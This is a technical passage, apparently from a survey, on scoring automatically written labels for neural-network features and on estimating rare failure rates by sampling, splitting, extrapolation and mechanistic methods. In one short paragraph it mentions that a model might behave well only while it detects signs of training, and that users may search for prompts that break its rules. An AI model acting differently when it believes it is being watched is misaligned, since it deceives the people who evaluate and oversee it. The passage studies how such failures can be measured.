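A false label can get a perfect score when a test uses only the five texts that activate a neuron most strongly and five random texts. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest texts all contain "2000", so the label fits them. Only a random text that contains "2001" can reveal the error. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

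### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the predicted activations with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge reads the label and a text and answers whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the text contains marked tokens, and the judge answers whether they fit the label. The feature fires on the marked tokens in only some of the texts.

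A typical test is small. For example, Boggust and colleagues used 50 texts on which the feature fired, drawn from ten levels of activation, and 50 random texts. Each text was 32 tokens long, and they showed the judge five at a time.

In detection, the texts on which the feature fires test reading (a), because all of them should fit the label. The other texts test reading (b), because none of them should fit it. Fuzzing applies the same test to individual tokens. Paulo and colleagues note that a label can do well on fuzzing by identifying the right tokens, even if it describes the wrong contexts. For example, suppose a feature fires on the word "bridge" only in texts about transport. The label "the word *bridge*" could still do well on fuzzing if the words marked in the other texts are unrelated.

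van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured whether a feature keeps its score when researchers change something that shouldn't matter. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in each experiment. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that the test is reliable, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run says almost nothing about its score in the next. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero.) The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

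| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of firing texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection is the most reliable test overall, but no test is reliable when the texts change. A different text collection can legitimately change a score, since a feature may respond to different things in computer code and in Wikipedia. That reason does not apply to two random draws from the same collection, yet for simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in the other about as much as expected by chance.

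The mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, even though the scores of individual features rose and fell. The choices in the table together explained more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder, which never accounted for more than about 11%. Small samples must be part of the problem, because with 50 texts on which a feature fires, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 0.19.

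Fuzzing does badly here even when only the wording of the label changes. Paulo and colleagues had found that, of their tests, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of how well 81 labels described the texts. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. That comparison used a single set of labels and settings, so it doesn't show that a feature would keep its fuzzing score with different ones.

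Detection and fuzzing are also cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that testing labels for 100,000 features, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 texts per feature, would cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. The cheapest form of simulation would cost $3,600.

### Why broad labels pass

Suppose a feature fires on the one text in 1,000 that mentions a bridge, and its label is "mentions transport", which fits 2% of all texts. In a detection test with 50 firing texts and 50 random others, the label fits all the firing texts and about one of the others, so it classifies about 99 of the 100 texts correctly. But of 100,000 texts, 2,000 mention transport and the feature fires on only 100 of them, so reading (b) fails for 95% of the texts that the label covers.

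The test can barely detect this error because half of its texts come from the 0.1% on which the feature fires. Oikarinen and colleagues give a smaller example. A neuron is tested on photos of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires on the dogs and the cat. Both "animal" and the correct label, "pet", fit those three photos. Only the other three photos show that "animal" is too broad.

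They also measured the damage with their sanity check for broad labels, which doubles the positive annotations. With inputs drawn uniformly, correlation fell in 99.9% of tests. When half the inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations, as in simulation tests, it fell in only 60%. They then scored right and wrong labels for neurons whose concepts they already knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer. On a scale where 1 means every right label scores higher than every wrong one, correlation reached 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with the mixture.

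A test that takes its firing texts only from the strongest activations misses a label's errors on weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest activations are more concise and specific, but become less accurate as activations weaken. They therefore draw ten firing texts from each tenth of the activation range.

Better non-firing texts can help detect labels that are too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds as many as 50 texts on which the tested feature does not fire but a feature with a similar direction does. For the bridge feature, these might mention tunnels or ferries. The label "mentions transport" would fit most of them, so it would lose its high score.

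### Writing new texts

Another way to test reading (b) is to have a language model write texts that contain the concept and measure the feature's sensitivity, which is the share of those texts on which it fires. If the model writes the texts from the label, low sensitivity can mean that the label is wrong or that the feature misses cases it should catch.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two by leaving the label out:

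1. They collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires, ten of them with the strongest activations.
2. GPT-4.1-mini reads the passages and writes ten new ones that share whatever the originals have in common.
3. They run the network on the new passages and count how many make the feature fire.

They applied this to a million-unit autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Chance can't explain so many failures. A feature that fires on 90% of suitable texts has a 0.16% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, so chance would produce only about two such features among 1,347.

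The generated passages might not have expressed the intended meaning, so people compared passages with a feature's original examples without knowing which were generated and which were real. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of the real passages that had activated it.

One known cause is feature absorption. A feature for mathematics can fail to fire on algebra because the autoencoder has a separate algebra feature, and using one unit instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 units to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The study covers only fairly common features. It excluded any that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened, which left 2,061 of the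 10,000 sampled.

The method never uses the label, so it can show that a feature is unreliable but not that its label is right. When Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to the prompt, the new passages activated the features less often, apparently because many labels were too general.

Generating texts from the label tests the label itself, but labels that are too narrow can still pass. If a feature fires on all bridges and its label is "mentions a suspension bridge", the feature will fire on every text written to fit the label. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on generated texts alone. Testing a label under reading (a) requires texts on which the feature fires, whatever they are about.

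### When the judge is wrong

Sampling texts uniformly would expose labels that are too broad or too narrow, but for rare concepts it magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes, as it did with the workers' mistakes in the lizard example. Suppose 100 of 100,000 texts mention a bridge and the feature fires on exactly those, so the label is perfect. Suppose also that the judge is wrong on 3% of the texts that mention a bridge and 3% of those that don't.

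| | Judge: bridge | Judge: no bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 97 | 3 |
| Feature does not fire | 2,997 | 96,903 |

Reading (a) still looks good, because the judge finds a bridge in 97% of the texts where the feature fires. Reading (b) looks very poor, because the feature fires on only 97 of the 3,094 texts where the judge finds a bridge, or 3%. The correlation between the judge's answers and the feature's firing is 0.17 instead of 1.

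A perfect judge could produce almost the same table for a label that is too broad, such as one that fits 3,000 texts, including all those that mention a bridge. The table therefore doesn't show whether the label or the judge is at fault. To find out, someone has to read a sample of the 2,997 disagreements and check whether they mention a bridge.

In a detection test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts, the same judge would be right on about 97% of each, and the label would score about 0.97. Balanced samples thus keep the judge's random errors from greatly lowering the scores of correct labels, but they also allow labels that are too broad to pass.

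Three percent is a realistic error rate. *C2R* (2026), which proposes a training method for autoencoders, reports that GPT-5-mini matched human judgements 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, and GPT-5-mini and the humans answered yes equally often, about 5.5% of the answers were yes, and humans disagreed with about a quarter of GPT-5-mini's yes answers.

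As with human workers, using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and language models may all make the same one, such as counting dental bridges as bridges. In *C2R*, scores from GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, which shows that the two models judge similarly, but both could still be wrong in the same cases.

### Good scores without a good label

A judge may also be able to guess the answers from how the test was built. Chen examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels. The firing texts are 17 tokens long, and 91% of them have their strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label or the text, has a balanced accuracy of 0.979. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of correct answers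 on firing and non-firing texts.) The language models used as judges reached 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from what is probably the right version of the code. If the marks in the non-firing texts were in random places instead, the rule would score 0.880. The rule gives the wrong answer on only a few texts, and the judges rarely followed it on those, so they may not have used the rule at all. Even so, a score of 0.84 on such a test is weak evidence for a label.

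A simple control is to repeat the test with labels from other features. Chen did this for simulation on texts cut at random places. With Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator, the average score was 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so the right labels carried information.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Pythia language models with random weights as a control. They trained autoencoders on the activations of these models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and judged the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar to those for the trained networks. The scores fell to nearly chance only when each token received a new random vector every time it occurred.

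The labels of the random networks' features may well be right. These features mostly fire on one token or a few, and even a network with random weights gives the word "bridge" a recognisable vector. A feature can detect that vector, in which case a high score for the label "the word *bridge*" is justified under readings (a) and (b). But we can't conclude from the score that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

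### Changing the feature

Reading (e) requires an intervention. Paulo and colleagues let the language model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation changed. A second model then measures how probable the label is given each continuation. The intervention score is the average of

log P(label | changed text) − log P(label | normal text).

If the label "words about reputation" has probability 0.02 given the changed text and 0.005 given the normal text, the log probabilities differ by ln 4, or about 1.4. A strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same words every time, which would make almost any feature easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

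In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, autoencoder features had higher intervention scores than random features. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One feature made the model write words about reputation, although no simple label described the texts that activated it. This feature would count as meaningless in a test of readings (a) to (d).

The effect may therefore need its own label. *From Input to Output* (2026) writes one label from the texts that activate a feature and another from the outputs that an intervention makes more or less likely. A judge model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports a connection between the two. This keeps "fires on bridges" separate from "makes the model write about bridges", but the rating again depends on a judge model.

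A steering score also doesn't show whether a feature matters at the values it takes on ordinary texts. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using interchange interventions, which copy in a value that the neuron had on a real text. They tested neurons with matching GPT-4 labels, random neurons, and neurons whose activations were high on the relevant words and low on others. The last group had far more effect than the other two. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. So some neurons did carry the concepts, but the effect came from hundreds of them together.

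## How often a label fails, and failures too rare to sample

Most labels are wrong on some inputs, so a label's error rate is often more useful to know than whether it is ever wrong. Computing this rate exactly is intractable in general. Random sampling estimates it well if errors are fairly common, but very rare errors need other methods.

### Counting the counterexamples

The feature B(x, z) from the 3-SAT construction has the label "the last pixel is brighter than one half". If every pixel is black or white, the label is wrong on exactly those images where z = 0 and x is a satisfying assignment, so each satisfying assignment gives one counterexample. In the example with three clauses, each clause excludes a different one of the eight assignments, leaving five, so the label is wrong on 5 of the 16 images. An algorithm that could compute this share for every network could count the satisfying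 assignments of every 3-SAT formula, and that problem is #P-complete.

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, proved that such counting is #P-hard for binarized networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved the same for ReLU networks, using the reduction by Katz and colleagues. Their proof needs its restriction to black and white inputs, which they treat as a simplification, because the original reduction also accepts grey inputs that match no assignment. The feature A(x) avoids this problem by penalizing grey. It reaches 1 only on satisfying assignments, so if the number of grey levels is finite, one can count those assignments by raising the threshold to just below 1 and counting the inputs on which the feature fires.

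Marzari and colleagues also count counterexamples exactly on small networks. They use a verifier to check whether a region contains any counterexample, and whether it contains any input that is not one. If both answers are yes, they cut the region in half and repeat. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this took three to four hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

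### Additive and relative error

An approximate count may be enough, but how hard it is to get depends on how one measures the error. Let p be the share of inputs on which the label is wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random inputs suffice to estimate p within an additive error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, for any network.

An estimate of the label's failure rate p that is right to within a factor of 2 lies between p/2 and 2p, so it is zero exactly when p is zero. An algorithm that always produced such an estimate would therefore decide whether the label has any counterexample, which is NP-hard. The same argument works for a factor of a million. Allowing the algorithm to make random choices doesn't help much. Baluta and colleagues point out that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for such estimates would imply NP = RP, where RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that such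 algorithms can solve with no false yes answers and a limited chance of a false no.

Small relative errors are still possible when a logic solver happens to be fast. Baluta and colleagues translate a binarized network and a claim about it into a logical formula, then divide the formula's solutions at random into small groups and count one group to estimate the total. A common way to divide them is to add random conditions such as "an odd number of x₂, x₅ and x₉ are 1", each removing about half of the solutions. If seven solutions remain after ten such conditions, the estimate is 7 × 2^10 = 7,168. Their program finished 97.1% of 1,056 counts within 24 hours each, on networks with up to 51,410 parameters. The running time did not depend on the number of solutions, which helps when failures are rare.

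Marzari and colleagues also offer an approximate method, but its error is closer to additive. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it took about four hours to produce intervals roughly three percentage points wide, such as 2.35% to 5.22%. For a claim with no counterexamples, the intervals started at 0% and ended between 2.3% and 2.9%. Plain sampling would have been more precise. The method draws 3 million random inputs to choose where to cut a region, and by Hoeffding's inequality that many inputs are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 99% confidence.

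### When the sample contains no failures

Suppose a researcher checks n random texts and the label is right on all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn).

If a label fails at a rate of 3/n or more, the chance that a sample of n texts contains no failures is at most e^(−3), or just under 5%. A researcher who finds no failures in n texts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Three hundred texts without a failure give a bound of 1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. A single failure in the sample raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

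Hoeffding's inequality would bound the failure rate at about 0.0008 for three million clean texts. This bound is weaker because it has to hold for every failure rate, including rates near one half, where samples vary the most.

A judge that wrongly reports a failure on one text in 1,000 produces about 3,000 false alarms in three million texts, and someone has to read them all. Missed failures are harder to notice. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound of 3/n applies only to the failures it detects, and the bound for all failures is 6/n.

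### When such small rates matter

A researcher sorting through thousands of features can ignore an error rate of one in a million. The same rate would matter to a company that blocks every reply on which a feature labelled "instructions for building a weapon" fires, because with ten million replies a day, the label would fail ten times a day.

If even one failure is unacceptable, testing takes more inputs than the system will ever receive. For a 95% chance of no failure in N uses, the failure rate must be below about 0.05/N. Showing this by sampling takes about 3 × N/0.05 = 60N test inputs with no failures among them.

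Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, argue that tiny probabilities also matter because an input that almost never occurs in testing can become common in use, for example when users search for prompts that break the model's rules. A model might also behave well only while it detects signs that it is in training. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic output under a test distribution wide enough to give every possible later input at least a small probability, and a rate as low as 10^−12 could be alarming in such a test.

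A failure rate is less useful against an attacker who can find the failures directly. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) that the distance to the closest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution Q, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. Each failure x in the sample counts with the weight D(x)/Q(x), where D(x) is its probability under the original distribution, and all other inputs count as zero. The average is right in expectation because, summing over all failures x,

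Σ Q(x) × D(x)/Q(x) = Σ D(x),

which is the failure rate. The only requirement is that every failure has a positive probability under Q.

Suppose each text consists of two words drawn independently, and "dentist" and "bridge" each have probability 0.001 in either position. The label fails only on "dentist bridge", so the failure rate is one in a million. Suppose Q raises the probability of "dentist" in the first position and of "bridge" in the second to 1/2. Then a quarter of the texts drawn from Q are failures, each with weight (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004, and multiplying 0.25 by this weight gives the true failure rate of one in a million. An estimate from 1,000 texts drawn from Q is typically within about 5% of that rate, whereas plain sampling takes a million texts on average to find one failure.

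This works only if Q covers all the important failures. Suppose the label also fails on "guitar bridge", which is as common as "dentist bridge", but the researcher hasn't thought of it. The true rate is now two in a million. Because Q makes "dentist" more likely, it halves the probability of "guitar", and "guitar bridge" makes up one text in 4,000. About 78% of 1,000-text samples contain no "guitar bridge" and give an estimate of around one in a million. The rest give about five in a million or more. The estimates average to the true rate, but most are too low, and the researcher can't tell this from those samples.

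Wu and Hilton choose Q automatically with gradients, which approximate how much each token replacement would raise the model's score for the unwanted output. One version adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately, so it can miss failures that depend on combinations of tokens, such as the last two being the same. The other takes a random walk through the texts, replacing one token at a time and visiting higher-scoring texts more often. Either version gives an estimate of zero if it finds no failing text.

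### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure in steps that are each fairly common. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. It needs a score that measures how close an input is to failing. For a feature that should fire only on bridges, this could be its activation on texts without a bridge. Webb and colleagues use the following version:

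1. Draw N random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the new level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Change each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the level. A further acceptance rule keeps the inputs distributed as they would be in a random sample of all inputs above the level.
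5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the point of failure, then multiply the shares that survived.

If five rounds each keep 10% of the inputs and 40% of the final inputs are failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 claims about the network and found 172 of them false. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, while plain sampling with ten billion inputs per claim missed eight. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough to compare them.

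Splitting saves computation only when failures are very rare. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and changed each one 1,000 times per round, so each round takes ten million runs of the network. The example with a failure rate of four in a million would need 50 million runs. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would find about 200 failures, enough for a good estimate. At a failure rate of 10^−12, splitting would need about 120 million runs, while plain sampling would need an average of a trillion runs to find each failure.

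If the label has no counterexamples, the level never reaches the point of failure. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the estimate drops below a chosen minimum and report zero, which does not prove that the label has no counterexamples. For the feature A(x), a natural score is its total before the last ReLU, which rises with the number of true clauses. But an assignment with only one false clause may differ from every satisfying assignment in half of its variables. Small changes that never lower the score may then fail to reach a satisfying assignment, in which case the method reports zero for a false label.

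### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton describe a case where searching for failures is hopeless. A model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a given code. One can still estimate the probability of each code as 2^−256 by treating the codes as random.

Activation extrapolation applies this idea to ordinary networks. The researcher records activations on a manageable number of inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often activations drawn from that distribution would produce a failure.

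The result depends heavily on the shape of the fitted distribution. Suppose a feature's activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the feature fires when its activation exceeds 7. Under a normal distribution, it fires with probability 1.3 × 10^−12. Under a symmetric distribution with the same mean and standard deviation but exponential tails, the probability is 2.5 × 10^−5, about 20 million times higher. In either case, the feature would probably not fire on any of 10,000 sampled texts.

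Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, takes n vectors from the end of the network and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favours the unwanted output and one containing everything else. It combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial vectors, so 65,536 real vectors give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then calculates what share of the artificial vectors would produce the unwanted output. The method doesn't assume that the vectors' distribution has a particular shape.

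The method treats the two parts as independent but ensures only the weaker condition that they are uncorrelated. For example, suppose the pair (a, b) takes the values (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. Then a and b are uncorrelated, although a determines b. Drawing a and b independently produces the pair (0, 1) with probability 2/9, so the method would estimate a 22% rate for a failure that requires this pair, even though the pair never occurs.

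Artificial vectors also make labels hard to check, because they have no corresponding text. The method can estimate how often the bridge feature fires, but nobody can tell whether an artificial vector represents a mention of a bridge. The method can still test whether the feature fires only on bridges if no text in the distribution mentions one, as with random strings of digits.

### A comparison on small language models

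Wu and Hilton's experiments covered only outputs, not features. They estimated how often a given token was the model's top prediction for the next token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and English words, with nearly every token drawn independently. For each model and kind of text, they ran 4.3 billion samples to measure the true rates and selected 256 tokens with rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could then use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

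Both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than fitting a normal distribution. The normal distribution was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Adjusting each position separately worked best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. (The reference rates are themselves rough at the lower end, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four cases of an event with rate 10^−9.)

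Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Several methods often returned zero, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has the true rates in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user set the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. They also apply multilevel splitting to the activations at the end of the network instead of to texts. When the two errors were penalized about equally, this method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly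 tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency helps when a feature guards against dangerous replies, because underestimating its failure rate does more harm than overestimating it.

Parulekar and Liu start their splitting from a distribution fitted to the activations, so their method still depends on choosing the right shape for the tails. They also targeted output tokens. Estimating how often a feature fires should be no harder in principle, since a feature fires when one number exceeds a threshold, whereas a token must score higher than more than 48,000 others. But neither study measured how accurate the methods are for features.

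### Estimates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on estimates calculated from a network's weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that the aim is to infer a model's rate of catastrophic failure without having seen a single failure.

The average activation of a single ReLU neuron is easy to calculate without running it on any inputs. Suppose its weights are 3 and 4, its bias is zero, and its two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum is then normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average activation is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

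In later layers, the inputs are no longer exactly normal or independent. The researchers use cumulant propagation, which passes a list of summary statistics from layer to layer. The list begins with means, variances and covariances, and longer lists also describe how groups of three or more activations vary together. More statistics make the estimate more accurate but take longer to compute.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for ReLU networks with random weights. For networks of a fixed depth, the time needed for a given accuracy grows more slowly with width than it does for sampling, so the method wins once the layers are wide enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. It also helped with rare events. With about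 as much arithmetic as N samples require, the relative error was sometimes below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N. (The program was often slower than sampling in actual running time, because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware.)

### What such an estimate guarantees

The guarantee for random networks is that the squared error is small on average over all random choices of the weights. It does not bound the error for any particular network, so it cannot certify that a given feature fails on fewer than one in a million inputs.

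The general goal behind this work is the matching sampling principle, which the talk *Low probability estimation* describes as a conjecture. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, every network should have an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The explanation can be in a formal language that no human understands. The algorithm must accurately answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure, but the term has no formal definition yet.

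Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. Estimating a failure rate p from N samples gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. An algorithm that always answers "zero" has squared error p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/(N + 1). An algorithm can therefore meet the error bound in the principle without detecting failures too rare to sample. The researchers expect an algorithm that matches sampling on every network to do much better on networks with a lot of structure, which they believe trained networks have.

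One example is a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the estimates to get 10^−18. Finding the failure by sampling it directly would take about 10^18 inputs.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* lists 3-SAT formulas with random clauses among several problems for which it has methods. This is compatible with #P-hardness because the methods only have to be accurate on average over random formulas. For example, a random clause is true for 7/8 of all assignments, so m random clauses are all true for a share of (7/8)^m on average. For the formula with all eight clauses on three variables, this gives 34%, but the true share is zero. A good explanation would have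 to include the fact that every assignment makes one of these clauses false.

Trained networks can contain much more complicated structure than this. The method for random networks does not cover them because it tracks the statistics that matter most when the weights are random, and training can make other statistics important. The Alignment Research Center has made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer is trained. For larger networks, the plan is to build the explanation during training, alongside the weights.

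The algorithm would not have to check whether the explanation is true. The researchers consider this acceptable because the estimates would still be accurate on average over the randomness in training. But anyone who used an estimate for one particular label would have to trust the explanation, and if the explanation were wrong, the estimate could be far off. If the three conditions in the earlier example always occur together, the true failure rate is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.
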